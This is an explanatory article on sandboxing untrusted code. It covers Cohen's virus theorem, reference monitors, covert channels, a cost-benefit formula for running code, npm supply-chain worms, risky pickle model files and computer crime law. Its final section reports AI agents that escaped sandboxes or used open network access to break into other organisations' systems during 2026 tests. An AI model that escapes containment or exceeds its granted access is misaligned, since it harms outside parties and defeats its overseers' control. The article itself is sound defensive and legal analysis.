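# Running untrusted or hostile code: when it is justified and how sandboxes contain it

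## Untrusted code, hostile code and the idea of a sandbox

A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can read, change and contact. People build sandboxes to run programs they don't have enough reason to trust. A malware analyst runs a virus to learn what it does. A browser runs code from every site its user visits, a cloud provider runs programs for unrelated customers on the same machine, and an AI laboratory lets a language model write programs and run them. In each case, someone wants the result of running the program without exposing their own files, or a third party's network, to whatever else it may do.

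The problem is about as old as shared computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, traced it to the 1960s. When a computer served one user at a time, operators could isolate each run. Time-sharing ended that separation by keeping several people's programs in memory at once, so the operating system had to restore it. Most of this is done by the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls hardware, memory and files on behalf of programs.

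### What a program can do by default

On an ordinary desktop computer or server, a program runs with the full authority of the user who starts it. Suppose someone downloads a short script for renaming holiday photographs by date. The job requires access to one folder. The script can nevertheless read nearly everything its user can read, including tax returns, private letters and often the logins that a browser has saved. It can delete the same files, along with any backup on a connected drive, and it can open a network connection and send copies to any address its author chose. Without administrator rights it cannot replace the operating system or read another user's files, but on a personal computer most of what is worth stealing belongs to the one user. (Phones and browsers are the main exceptions, because their makers put each app or page in a sandbox from the start.)

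Cohen (1987) wrote in *Computer Viruses* that "a program always acts as a surrogate for a user". In November 1983 he had tested this by hiding a virus in a new program that displayed Unix file structures as pictures, and announcing the program on the system's bulletin board. When someone ran the program, the virus gained that user's permissions and could infect the user's own programs, which could then spread it to other users. The virus gained all rights on the system in each of five trials, in under 30 minutes on average and once in under five. Cohen had deliberately avoided using any flaw in the software, so the virus relied only on permissions that users already had.

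### Untrusted, faulty and hostile programs

Code is untrusted when the person running it lacks sufficient reason to rely on its behaviour. The term describes what that person knows, and most untrusted code is harmless. Faulty code does damage by mistake, as when the renaming script overwrites two pictures that share a date. Hostile code acts against the interests of the person running it, either because its author designed it to or because it selects such actions itself. The second possibility matters for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools and able to take a series of actions towards a goal.

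Safeguards against mistakes do not protect against attacks. Anderson rejected the inference that operating systems must be secure because they already have to survive "buggy" programs. The systems of his day gave limited protection against accidents and almost none against someone who set out to break in. An attacker searches for an unguarded path and needs to find it only once, whereas a bug hits one only by chance.

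### The parts of a sandbox

The renaming script can run in a sandbox. The machine that provides the sandbox is the *host*, and the system or program running inside it is the *guest*. To open a file or a network connection, the script has to send the kernel a request, called a *system call*, and a sandbox can refuse it.

The *attack surface* is all the code and services outside the sandbox that the script can reach and might abuse, such as the system calls still open to it, a shared folder or a printing service. The *trusted computing base* is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the isolation to hold, such as the processor, the kernel and the sandboxing software itself. The two overlap, but a company database that the guest can contact over the network belongs only to the attack surface, because the isolation would hold even if the database failed.

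An *escape* means gaining access beyond the sandbox through a flaw in its boundary. If the owner shares the whole disk with the sandbox by mistake and the script reads the tax returns, that is not an escape, because the script used access it had been given. The owner can correct that mistake by changing the settings, whereas an escape calls for a software fix. *Egress* is network traffic that leaves the sandbox. The *blast radius* is the most damage a program could do with the access it has or can obtain. For the script outside any sandbox, it covers all the user's files and online accounts.

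### Why inspection cannot settle the question

All this would be unnecessary if one could examine a program first and run only the safe ones. For a script of twenty lines one often can. Cohen showed in the 1980s that no method can do it for every program. By a virus he meant a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, argued by contradiction:

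1. Suppose a procedure D exists that takes any program and always answers correctly, "virus" or "not a virus".
2. Write a program C that contains D and applies it to C itself.
3. Build C so that it does the opposite of the verdict. If D answers "virus", C infects nothing. If D answers "not a virus", C infects another program.
4. Either answer is then false, so D cannot exist.

The same argument applies to behaviour other than infection, so there can be no perfect detector of programs that delete the user's photographs, for example. Later writers have extended the reasoning to superintelligent programs. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review other questions about malware that are undecidable in the same sense, including whether a program contains behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off.

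Watching the program run does not solve the problem, because a virus uses the same system services as legitimate software. A detector would still need a definition of legitimate use. Cohen gave the example of a compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's text into a runnable program. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is legitimate software, but it meets his definition of a virus.

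The theorem rules out only a procedure that is right about every program. A procedure that sometimes answers "cannot tell" is still possible, and so is one that raises false alarms. For example, a scanner that rejects every program misses no viruses. Cohen stressed that for any particular virus, some detection scheme can catch it. His sample virus marked infected files with a fixed number in the first line, and a few lines of code were enough to refuse any file with that mark. An attacker could defeat the check just as easily by changing the number. *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (3OHA, 2024) discusses Cohen's theorem alongside a later result, that undetectable viruses exist. The later result qualifies his claim about particular viruses, which is safe for one fixed piece of code but less certain for a virus that keeps rewriting itself as it spreads. *On the Impossibility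 of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) concludes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that defenders should aim for methods that work well on the programs they actually meet.

Program C is contrived, but inspection also falls short in practice for more ordinary reasons. Many programs are too long to read or come without source code. Malware writers scramble their code to make it harder to read. Some programs download more code after they start, so the file being inspected is only part of what will run. Even complete source code can mislead. Cohen describes a compiler that inserts a secret way in for its author whenever it compiles a system's login program, and copies this hidden code into each new version of itself that it compiles. A reviewer would find nothing wrong in the login program's source, because the compiler adds the secret way in only to the compiled program.

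Cohen concluded that the only provably safe policy was "isolationism", meaning no sharing between users, and he conceded that nobody who wants to benefit from other people's work can accept it. A sandbox is a compromise between that policy and the default of running programs without such limits. It lets a program run but restricts what it can do, whether or not the program is hostile. The principles behind those restrictions date from the early 1970s.

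### The reference monitor

The first volume of the Air Force study, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), addressed computers whose users held different security clearances and could write their own programs. Its central proposal was the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by any program to use any other program, data or device against a list of what that program's user may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted actions in the cells. The renaming script's row would have "read" and "write" under the photograph folder and blanks everywhere else.

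Anderson set three requirements for such a mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, it must operate on every access, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. Without the third, nobody has grounds for believing that it meets the other two.

He then applied the requirements to a commercial system of the time, the Honeywell 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, much as a reference monitor would. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check did not cover every access. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Several teams had already broken into the operating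 system.

Such break-in exercises could not replace the third requirement because, as Anderson observed, they reveal individual flaws but leave the owners unsure whether the system is secure, even when testers find no holes. Designers of general-purpose systems have since mostly given up on this requirement. A modern kernel has millions of lines of code, all of which become part of the trusted computing base of any sandbox that relies on it. Anderson's panel also sketched another approach, in which a small control program divides the hardware among users and gives each a separate virtual machine with an operating system of their choice.

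### Confinement and covert channels

A reference monitor can stop a program from opening a file it has no right to, but it does not control what the program does with data it needs for its job. A tax calculator has to see its customer's income, and it might pass the figures on to its author. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) introduced the name *confinement problem* for the problem of running a borrowed program so that it can transmit information only to the person who called it.

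Lampson listed the ways he could think of for a program to leak data. The program might remember the data until its owner next called it. It might write to a file that its owner can read, or send the owner a message. It might hide a few digits in the bill for its services, which the owner is entitled to receive. It might also vary how heavily it uses the processor, so that another program on the same machine could read a signal from the slowdowns. Lampson called this last kind of path a *covert channel*, meaning one that was not intended to carry information at all.

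Lampson considered it impractical to forbid a confined program from calling any other program, since even the operating system's routine handling of memory and processor time can carry a signal. He proposed letting it call only programs that are also confined or that the customer trusts. The customer would also fix in advance everything that goes into the remaining channels, including the bill, and the operating system would enforce those settings, slowing the program down if necessary. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

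Where full enforcement is impractical, Lampson suggested capping the rate of the leak. A cap protects large secrets better than small ones. At one bit per second, leaking a gigabyte of files would take about 250 years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes.

Confinement also works in only one direction, so a sandbox that keeps secrets in may not protect its owner's programs from alteration. In 1984 Cohen tried a virus on a Univac computer whose rules kept secret information from flowing down to users with lower clearance. The virus spread from a lower level to a higher one without breaking any rule.

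### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out principles for filling in the table of permissions. The best known is *least privilege*, which says that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires (reprinted for a university course in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, also called the blast radius. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse.

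A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, is the reasoning behind the *allowlist*, a list of permitted destinations or actions with everything else refused. If the owner forgets an entry on an allowlist, the program stops working and somebody notices, whereas a forgotten entry on a list of forbidden things doesn't interrupt the program and may leave a gap open for years.

Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* gives two everyday examples of least privilege: sudo, the Unix command that gives a user administrator rights for a single task, and User Account Control, the Windows prompt that appears before a program gains such rights. Both are useful, but neither would have stopped the renaming script, which can do all its damage without administrator rights. Least privilege protects personal files only when someone applies it to each program separately, knowing beforehand what the program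 needs. Underestimating those needs also causes problems. Cohen warned that cautious, imprecise controls make a system less and less usable for sharing, until it drifts back towards isolation.

### Preventing harm and observing it

A control that blocks an action and a control that records it can sit at the same point in a system, and vendors often sell both as security. To save the photographs, the sandbox has to refuse the script's request to delete them. If it logs the request and lets it proceed, the owner has only a record of the loss. Cohen's 1983 trials used both kinds of control. Traces in the virus showed him where it went, while access controls and his decision to trigger each infection by hand kept it contained.

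A record prevents harm only if someone acts on it before the harm is complete, and a stolen password can leave a machine in well under a second. Some harms leave no record to act on. Lampson pointed out that when a program computes wrong results, its customer at least has the evidence, whereas a leak generally gives no sign that it has happened. The owner of the photographs can restore them from a backup that the script could not reach, but nobody can call back a private letter once a copy has gone out. It is therefore far more important to refuse in advance when a program tries to send data out than when it tries to delete files. A malware analyst has to combine the two controls, letting the sample destroy decoy files to see how it behaves and refusing it any route to real ones.

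## Deciding whether to run the code

A sandbox reduces the harm a program can do but never eliminates it, so someone still has to decide whether to run it. A justified run meets five conditions: its purpose requires executing the code, no safer method would work, the possible loss is limited, someone can stop it, and people outside the sandbox are protected.

### The five conditions

Many questions about a program can be answered without running it. In September 2025, a worm (a self-copying program) called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Organisations wanted to know whether they had installed an infected package. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, advised them to check their lock files, which list the exact package versions that a project uses. They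 did not need to install a suspect package and see what happened for this.

If the job does need a program, a safer one may do it equally well. Some AI model files can execute code when a user loads them, for example. Many publishers also offer the same model in a file that cannot, so a user who picks the riskier file out of habit gains nothing.

The person starting the run should also be able to name the worst outcome beforehand and accept it. A developer who tries an unfamiliar package on an everyday laptop often can't. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes 19 malicious packages that searched the victim's machine for the logins developers use to publish software. When the malware found one, it could publish infected packages from the victim's account. The damage then extended to everyone who installed those packages,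 and the developer could not estimate it.

Stopping the program has to stop the harm, but sometimes it causes more. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* analyses a variant of the worm from May 2026 that left a background program running on the victim's machine with a stolen access token. If the owner revoked the token, which is the normal response to a theft, the background program wiped the owner's home directory. An owner who ran the code in a sandbox with nothing of value in it could delete the whole sandbox without that risk. But deleting the sandbox doesn't recover data that has already left it. Discussing the worm in *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025), GitHub, the code-hosting company that owns npm, warns that attackers can hold back some stolen tokens and start a new campaign weeks or months later.

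The last condition concerns people who had no say in the run. Suppose an analyst runs a spam-sending program on a disposable machine with an open internet connection. The analyst has a good reason, has nothing to lose and can switch the machine off at any time, but strangers receive the spam. (Whether the law permits such a run is a separate question.)

### Comparing the gain with the expected loss

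Many runs meet the conditions only in part, for example because the sandbox is good but imperfect. For these it helps to compare the gain with the expected cost. The run is worthwhile if

V > C + h(L_in + e·L_out)

where

- V is the gain over the best alternative to running the code,
- C is the cost of the sandbox,
- h is the chance that the code acts harmfully,
- e is the chance that harmful code gets out, whether by an escape or through access left open by mistake,
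- L_in is the loss if the harmful code stays in, and
- L_out is the further loss if it gets out.

V already reflects the first two conditions. If reading the code would answer the question just as well, V is zero and running the code can't be worthwhile.

This example uses invented figures, in dollars. A small firm wants to convert old records with a program by an unknown author. Converting them by hand would cost 2,000 more, so V = 2,000. Preparing a sandbox costs 100. The firm estimates a 30% chance that the program will behave harmfully. If it does harm inside the sandbox, the firm loses 50 in staff time. If it gets out, it can steal the customer database, and the firm would lose 5,000,000.

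With a strong sandbox, e might be 0.0001. The expected cost is then 100 + 0.3 × (50 + 500) = 265, so the firm should run the program. With a weak sandbox, where e is 0.05, the expected cost is 100 + 0.3 × (50 + 250,000) = 75,115, so the firm should not run it. The firm breaks even when e is about 0.13%. With no sandbox, C is zero and e is 1, so running the program would be worthwhile only if the chance of harmful behaviour were below about one in 2,500.

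### Many runs

Even a small chance of escape matters to a malware laboratory or a cloud provider, because it runs a great many programs. If 10,000 harmful programs run, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping the sandbox, the chance that at least one escapes is about 63% (1 − 0.9999^10,000).

The runs may still be worthwhile. With h at 0.3, it takes about 33,000 runs to meet 10,000 harmful programs. After expected losses, the average gain is still 1,735 per run, or about 58 million over the whole series. A large company could accept those losses, but a firm that would go bankrupt after losing 5 million might not survive long enough to earn the average gain.

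It is also doubtful that the runs are independent, because they may all rely on the same sandbox software. At the opposite extreme, there is a 0.01% chance that the software has a flaw, and every harmful program exploits it if it exists. The chance that any program escapes is then 0.01% instead of 63%, but if one escapes, all 10,000 do.

### Objections to the comparison

Hardly anyone knows e, and a clean record is weaker evidence than one might expect. If n harmful programs have run and none has escaped, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that e is below about 3/n. The firm in the example would need about 2,400 clean runs of harmful programs to show that its sandbox is better than break-even, and about 30,000 to support the figure of 0.0001. Those programs would also have to resemble the next one, and someone would have to have noticed any escapes. The old record is nearly irrelevant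 if an attacker has a zero-day, a software flaw for which no fix yet exists.

Estimates of h are sometimes better. GitHub reports that developers publish over 30,000 packages on npm each day and that hundreds of them contain malicious code, so h is around 1% or somewhat more for a new package picked at random. It should be much lower for a popular package with a long history, unless someone has taken over its maintainer's account.

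Losses also have heavy tails, meaning a few very large ones account for much of the total. Suppose that one incident in a thousand costs 10 billion and the rest cost 5 million each. The average loss is then about 15 million, and the firm's break-even point falls from 0.13% to about 0.04%. Someone who studied a hundred past incidents would have a 90% chance of seeing no 10 billion loss, and in that case would estimate the average at 5 million.

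Suppose that only 50,000 of the 5 million loss falls on the firm and the rest falls on its customers. With the weak sandbox, the firm's own expected cost is 865, so a firm that counts only its own losses will run the program and leave its customers with an expected loss of 74,250. Including the customers' losses in L_out corrects the calculation, but it doesn't mean the customers have consented, and the total can still favour a run in which the firm takes the gain and other people take the risk.

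These objections mean the formula cannot give a precise answer, but it is still useful for choosing between precautions because it shows which quantity to reduce. The table starts from the firm's weak sandbox and changes one figure at a time.

| Change | Expected cost | Run? |
|---|---|---|
| None (e = 0.05) | 75,115 | No |
| L_in falls from 50 to 0 | 75,100 | No |
| h falls from 0.3 to 0.15 | 37,608 | No |
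| e falls from 0.05 to 0.0001 | 265 | Yes |
| L_out falls from 5,000,000 to 10,000 | 265 | Yes |

Looking into the author's reputation might halve h, but that would be far from enough. Moving the customer database out of reach, so that the worst loss is 10,000, does as much good as making the sandbox 500 times more reliable. The firm can also more easily check that the database is out of reach, by listing the files, logins and network connections that a program could reach if it got out.

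This is the main argument for a hard cap on loss, a rule that forbids any run whose worst outcome would cost more than a fixed amount, however unlikely that outcome is. A cap doesn't depend on an estimate of e, and it cuts off the heavy tail of losses. The firm can set it at a sum it could pay, including compensation to outsiders. But a cap also rules out some runs worth making. A cap of 1 million would have stopped the firm from using even the strong sandbox until it had moved the database, although the expected cost was only 265. A cap also depends on a complete list of what could be lost, since one forgotten login can lead to other accounts. Still, where e is a guess and the worst loss would ruin the firm or fall on outsiders, the firm should apply the cap first and use the formula only to choose among the runs that pass it.

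### A script on a web page

A web page's script usually passes the test of purpose, because many sites don't work without scripts. Someone who only wants to read an article, though, can often switch them off. The browser supplies the sandbox, so C is close to zero for the user, and closing the page normally stops the script. L_out is large, because a script that escaped the sandbox could reach the user's files. The decision therefore depends on e, which is mostly determined by the browser's maker.

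The maker has to consider how often the risk is repeated across all users. If a billion users each met ten harmful scripts a year (invented figures again), an e of 0.0001 would mean about a million break-ins a year, so a browser needs a far lower e than the firm with its old records. Users can help by installing updates promptly, because e rises once attackers learn of a flaw.

### A package with install scripts

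An npm package can include install scripts, commands that run automatically on the developer's machine during installation. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) notes that these scripts run with the user's full privileges, before the developer has called any of the package's code. Only 2.2% of packages declare such scripts, but the average package relies on 79 third-party packages. If the scripts were spread evenly, about five in six installations would run at least one.

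The Shai-Hulud worm exploited this in September 2025. The attackers used compromised maintainer accounts to add malicious install scripts to packages. On a machine that installed one, the worm searched for credentials, especially for GitHub and cloud services, sent them to the attackers and posted them in a public GitHub repository. Then it logged in to npm as the developer, inserted malicious code into other packages and published them. CISA, citing security companies' counts, put the number of compromised packages at over 500. A second wave in November added functions that destroyed data, and according to Clubic's *D'event-stream à Shai-Hulud, huit ans d'attaques forcent npm à se verrouiller*, it created about 25,000 GitHub repositories containing stolen secrets. The cryptocurrency company Trust Wallet attributed $8.5 million in losses to it.

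Running these scripts on a developer's usual machine failed most of the conditions. Most packages work without an install script, so there was often no need to run one. The loss had no limit, because each infected developer's credentials gave access to further packages, whose users had no protection. Clubic reports that researchers warned the npm company in 2016 about a possible worm, and that the company replied that automatic scripts made life simpler for millions of developers and that monitoring the registry would keep the risk manageable. In the formula's terms, the company saw a small V many times over and a low h, and it underestimated L_out.

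npm changed its policy in July 2026, and version 12 runs a dependency's install scripts only if the developer has put them on an allowlist, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The competing tool pnpm had blocked install scripts by default since January 2025. GitHub explains that attackers prefer install scripts because they don't have to wait for someone to use the package. npm's change removes that convenient route, but it doesn't protect developers who approve every script without looking or who keep an older version of npm.

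It also leaves other routes open. The 19 malicious packages from February 2026 ran when a developer's program imported them. In August, four weeks after the release of npm 12, a worm called ChainDrop compromised over 400 packages. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* found that the worm still relied on an install script but could also run when a developer opened an infected project in certain editing tools. The two billion monthly installs in the title of Muncaster (2026), *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, are the packages' normal use. The number of infected machines must be far smaller, because only people who installed a malicious version were exposed that way.

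A developer who needs a package therefore has to assume that it may run code at some point. GitHub recommends doing development work in a sandbox such as a virtual machine. That helps most if the sandbox holds no credentials for publishing, which limits L_out. Waiting before installing a new release is another easy precaution, and it lowers h without any change to the sandbox. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days before updating to a new release, except for security fixes, so that scanners and researchers have time to catch a malicious one.

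### A model file that can execute code

People who download an AI model mostly want its weights, the numbers it learned in training, but the download may also include a program. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Python carries them out when someone loads the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that those instructions can call almost any Python function, including ones that pass commands to the operating system. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a model file with an added command to delete everything on the disk. Loading a stranger's pickle file therefore means running untrusted code, even though it looks like opening a document.

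Safetensors, a format that the model-sharing site Hugging Face released in 2022, holds only the weights, so loading a file does not run its author's code. The format has also passed independent security audits. When a model is available in both formats, loading the pickle version fails the second condition. A model in Safetensors format may still be bad, since someone may have tampered with the weights.

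Pickle remains common. Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files, and about 21% offered their models only as pickle. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories. The two figures aren't directly comparable because *DITTO* counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the earlier figure included older ones.

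When only a pickle file exists, a restricted loader can reduce the risk without a full sandbox by carrying out only the instructions on an allowlist. The one built into PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has been the default since late 2024, but Kellas and colleagues found that it rejected at least one file in 15.4% of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories they examined. Some library makers responded by switching it off, which removes the protection for all their users. PickleBall, the researchers' own loader, derives a separate allowlist from each library's source code. In their tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. An attacker could still try to do harm using only permitted functions.

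A scanner examines the file before anyone loads it. Hugging Face's scanner, PickleScan, gave false alarms on 177 of 706 harmless models in tests by Qin and colleagues. People soon ignore a warning that is wrong that often. Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, simulates the loading instructions without executing the dangerous ones, then classifies each suspicious step by its context. On 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it missed no malicious file and averaged 0.7% false alarms. But the researchers assembled the test set themselves, and by the 3/n rule, the true miss rate could still be about 3% after 92 detections without a miss. That estimate also doesn't account for attackers adapting to DITTO.

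If a model exists only as a pickle file and fails to load in the restricted loader, a user can load it in a disposable sandbox without network access, convert it to safetensors there, and copy out only the converted file. This works when the model needs only its weights and a library the user already trusts.

### A known malware sample

With a known malware sample, h is close to 1, but running it can still be justified. With the firm's figures and the strong sandbox, the expected cost would rise from 265 to 650, still well below a gain of 2,000. The break-even value of e would fall from about 0.13% to about 0.04%.

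The first two conditions need more attention when the sample is known, because someone has usually studied it already. For example, to check whether a file is ChainDrop, one can compare its hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, with the one Elastic Security Labs identified. Running the sample makes sense for questions that existing reports and static analysis leave open, such as which servers a new variant contacts.

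Protecting outsiders is harder, because the behaviour an analyst wants to observe is often an attack on someone. *Pack-A-Mal* (2025) describes a test of a malicious software package for the cryptocurrency Solana, to which the researchers had added a component that steals more files. They ran it in a sandbox for ten seconds and recorded its commands, system calls and network connections. During the run, the demonstration's attacker server received a private key and a login key from inside the sandbox. The sample did not need to escape, because it had a network connection. This does no harm if the keys are decoys, and the analyst still gets the recording, but a real key would have given the attacker access to another system. A worm such as Shai-Hulud would have gone on to infect other people's packages. The sandbox for a known sample should therefore contain only decoys and have no route to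 real services, so that L_out stays small unless the sample breaks through the boundary.

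## Permission, law and duties to outsiders

A malware analyst can agree to lose their own disposable machine, but not to lose anything that belongs to someone else. Computer crime law makes much the same distinction. Running a virus on one's own computer is rarely an offence, but if the virus reaches a stranger's computer, the analyst may have committed one, depending largely on what they knew and intended beforehand.

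### Who has to agree

Anyone who wants to run hostile code on a machine first needs the owner's permission. An employee needs the employer's permission to run it on an office laptop, even one that nobody else uses. The network's operator has to agree too, because spam from one machine can get the operator's other addresses blocked, and security staff who don't know about the run may treat it as a real attack. On a rented machine, the cloud provider's terms also apply. Cloud contracts generally forbid customers from using the service to attack others, and a provider that receives complaints may suspend the account before the customer can explain that the run was research.

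Agreement is harder to get from people whose data the sample carries. An infected invoice may contain a customer's address, and a password-stealing program may arrive with an earlier victim's logins in its files. The analyst usually can't ask these people, but can encrypt the sample, remove personal details before sharing it, and keep it off public scanning services that pass files to their subscribers.

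None of these people can give permission on a stranger's behalf. Even if the owner, the network operator and the cloud provider all agree to the release of a worm, their agreement does not authorise it to enter anyone else's machine.

### Unauthorised access

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which dates from the 1980s. Its text, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, makes it a crime to obtain information from a "protected computer" by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. The term includes any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication, so it covers practically every machine on the internet.

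Other clauses deal with damage, which the Act defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. The most serious offence is to knowingly transmit a program and intentionally cause damage. It is also an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage. If the access causes both damage and financial loss, it is an offence even without recklessness.

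In 1988 Robert Morris released a worm that took down parts of the early internet, by accident according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026). An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the unauthorised access, whether or not he had intended the damage.

The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* has a similar test. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function, intending to gain access to a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person need not intend to access any particular computer, so someone who deliberately releases a worm to break into other people's machines can be guilty without having chosen a victim. Section 3 covers impairing a computer and, according to the textbook chapter *Computer misuse offences*, applies to recklessness as well as intent. The person must still know that the act is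 unauthorised.

### Making, holding and sharing harmful programs

Malware analysts collect programs that other people wrote to commit crimes. Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply such an "article" (a term that includes programs and data) intending that someone use it for an offence under the Act. It is also a crime to obtain one intending to use it that way. The maximum sentence is two years.

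The rule on supply matters most to analysts, because it also covers a person who supplies a program "believing that it is likely to be used" for an offence. An analyst who sends a sample to a colleague at a known laboratory faces little legal risk under this rule. Posting a working sample on an open forum is riskier, because a prosecutor could argue that the analyst knew who was likely to download it. Section 3A has no express exception for research, so the analyst's defence would be that they lacked criminal intent or belief.

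Article 6 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (the Budapest Convention) requires member states to criminalise making, distributing or possessing programs designed primarily for computer crime, but only where the person intends such a crime. It excludes work done for other purposes, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". States may opt out of most of the article, so the rules on possession vary from country to country.

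The UN Convention against Cybercrime includes a similar offence and exception. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect only after 40 states have ratified it, and even then researchers will depend on how each state writes the exception into its own law.

### Protection for good-faith research

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm to the public. The researcher must also use the findings primarily to make that type of computer or online service, or its users, safer, which rules out someone who finds a flaw and then extorts the owner.

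The policy guides prosecutors but doesn't change the statute. It also has no effect on civil claims, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out, so a computer's owner can still sue. The policy is also a poor fit for malware analysis, because an analyst who watches a captured worm break into a hospital's computer wasn't testing that computer for flaws and didn't avoid harm.

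Guinchard (2022) argues for stronger protection through a public interest defence in national law and the cybercrime treaties. A court could then consider whether the research was necessary and proportionate, even if the access was unauthorised. The UK has moved in this direction. In December 2025 its security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a legal defence for researchers who find and report flaws under certain safeguards. Such a defence would mainly help people who look for weaknesses in other people's systems and might do little for those who run malware.

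### The Menlo Report and a captured bot

An analyst can stay within the law and still treat outsiders badly. The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, sets out ethical principles for research on computers and networks. Its first three principles come from the Belmont Report of 1979, the basis of US rules for research on human subjects:

- **Respect for persons.** People should take part by informed consent, and researchers should also consider those whom the work affects indirectly.
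- **Beneficence.** Researchers should identify the likely benefits and harms, reduce the harms, and plan what to do if one occurs.
- **Justice.** The burdens and benefits should be shared fairly, so that nobody bears a risk just because they are easy to reach.
- **Respect for law and public interest.** Researchers should obey the law, be open about their methods and answer for the results.

Suppose an analyst has captured a bot, a program that takes orders over the internet from a controller. The analyst can find the controller only by letting the bot connect to the live internet, where it may also attack other people. Finding the controller might let the authorities shut down the whole network of bots and protect thousands of victims.

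The people the bot might attack can't consent, because nobody knows who they are. US research rules let an ethics board waive consent when a study poses minimal risk and could not practicably be done without the waiver. An attack on a stranger would not meet that standard. A few messages to the bot's controller might, although the controller's server is sometimes a hijacked computer whose owner is another victim.

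Beneficence requires the analyst to rule out safer methods first, such as static analysis or another laboratory's report. If none of them reveals the controller, the analyst should allow as little contact as possible, for as short a time as possible. The analyst may need only the first minute, in which a bot that sends ten spam messages a second would send 600, compared with 36,000 in an hour.

The analyst's legal position is also worse than it would be with an unfamiliar program, because someone who connects a bot to the internet knowing that it attacks other machines can hardly claim not to have expected the attack. The CFAA exempts lawfully authorised investigations by law enforcement agencies, so the analyst can hand the bot to the police if the work requires more than a private researcher may do.

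The run is therefore defensible if the sandbox lets out only the traffic needed to reach the controller, an ethics board has approved the plan, and someone watches throughout and can disconnect the bot at once. But some controllers check that a new bot can send spam before giving it orders. The analyst should not let the bot pass such a test, because the spam would certainly go to people who had no say, while the run might not lead to the network being shut down. This holds even though sending a few hundred spam messages to shut down a large criminal network may do less harm overall than leaving it running.

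Research papers of that period often gave readers too little information to judge such decisions. For *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (2012), Rossow and colleagues examined 36 academic papers from 2006 to 2011 whose experiments ran malware. About 40% of the papers came from the six highest-ranked security conferences. The team checked them against guidelines it had developed for correctness, transparency, realism and safety, and found that 71% described no security precautions. Papers from the leading conferences also had shortcomings.

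Some teams may have contained their malware well without mentioning it, so this doesn't mean that 71% of the experiments were unsafe. All the surveyed papers appeared before the final Menlo Report, so the survey can't show whether the report changed anything, and it is weak evidence about laboratories today.

### When an AI agent enters a stranger's system

In the bot case the analyst knows what the program does, but AI companies have said they did not expect several of their agents to break into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. Some of the agents had escaped from a sandbox, and others had used internet access that someone had left open by mistake.

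According to Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm told a US Senate hearing that the published accounts of the break-in by OpenAI's agent would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But that substitution adds a human being who intended the break-in, and the real case has none. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not rely on the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised.

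Treating the agent as a tool doesn't remove this difficulty. In early August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, ruled in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops on Amazon for its users. According to Techdirt, the court took the view that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the CFAA. If that reasoning extends to tests, someone at the AI company would be the person who accessed the stranger's system, but prosecutors would still have to show that this person intended to. The ruling also concerned only a preliminary injunction, and the agent was acting for human users. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, an August Reuters explainer in The Indian Express, cites law firms as saying that no court had yet considered how to determine intent when an AI program causes an intrusion.

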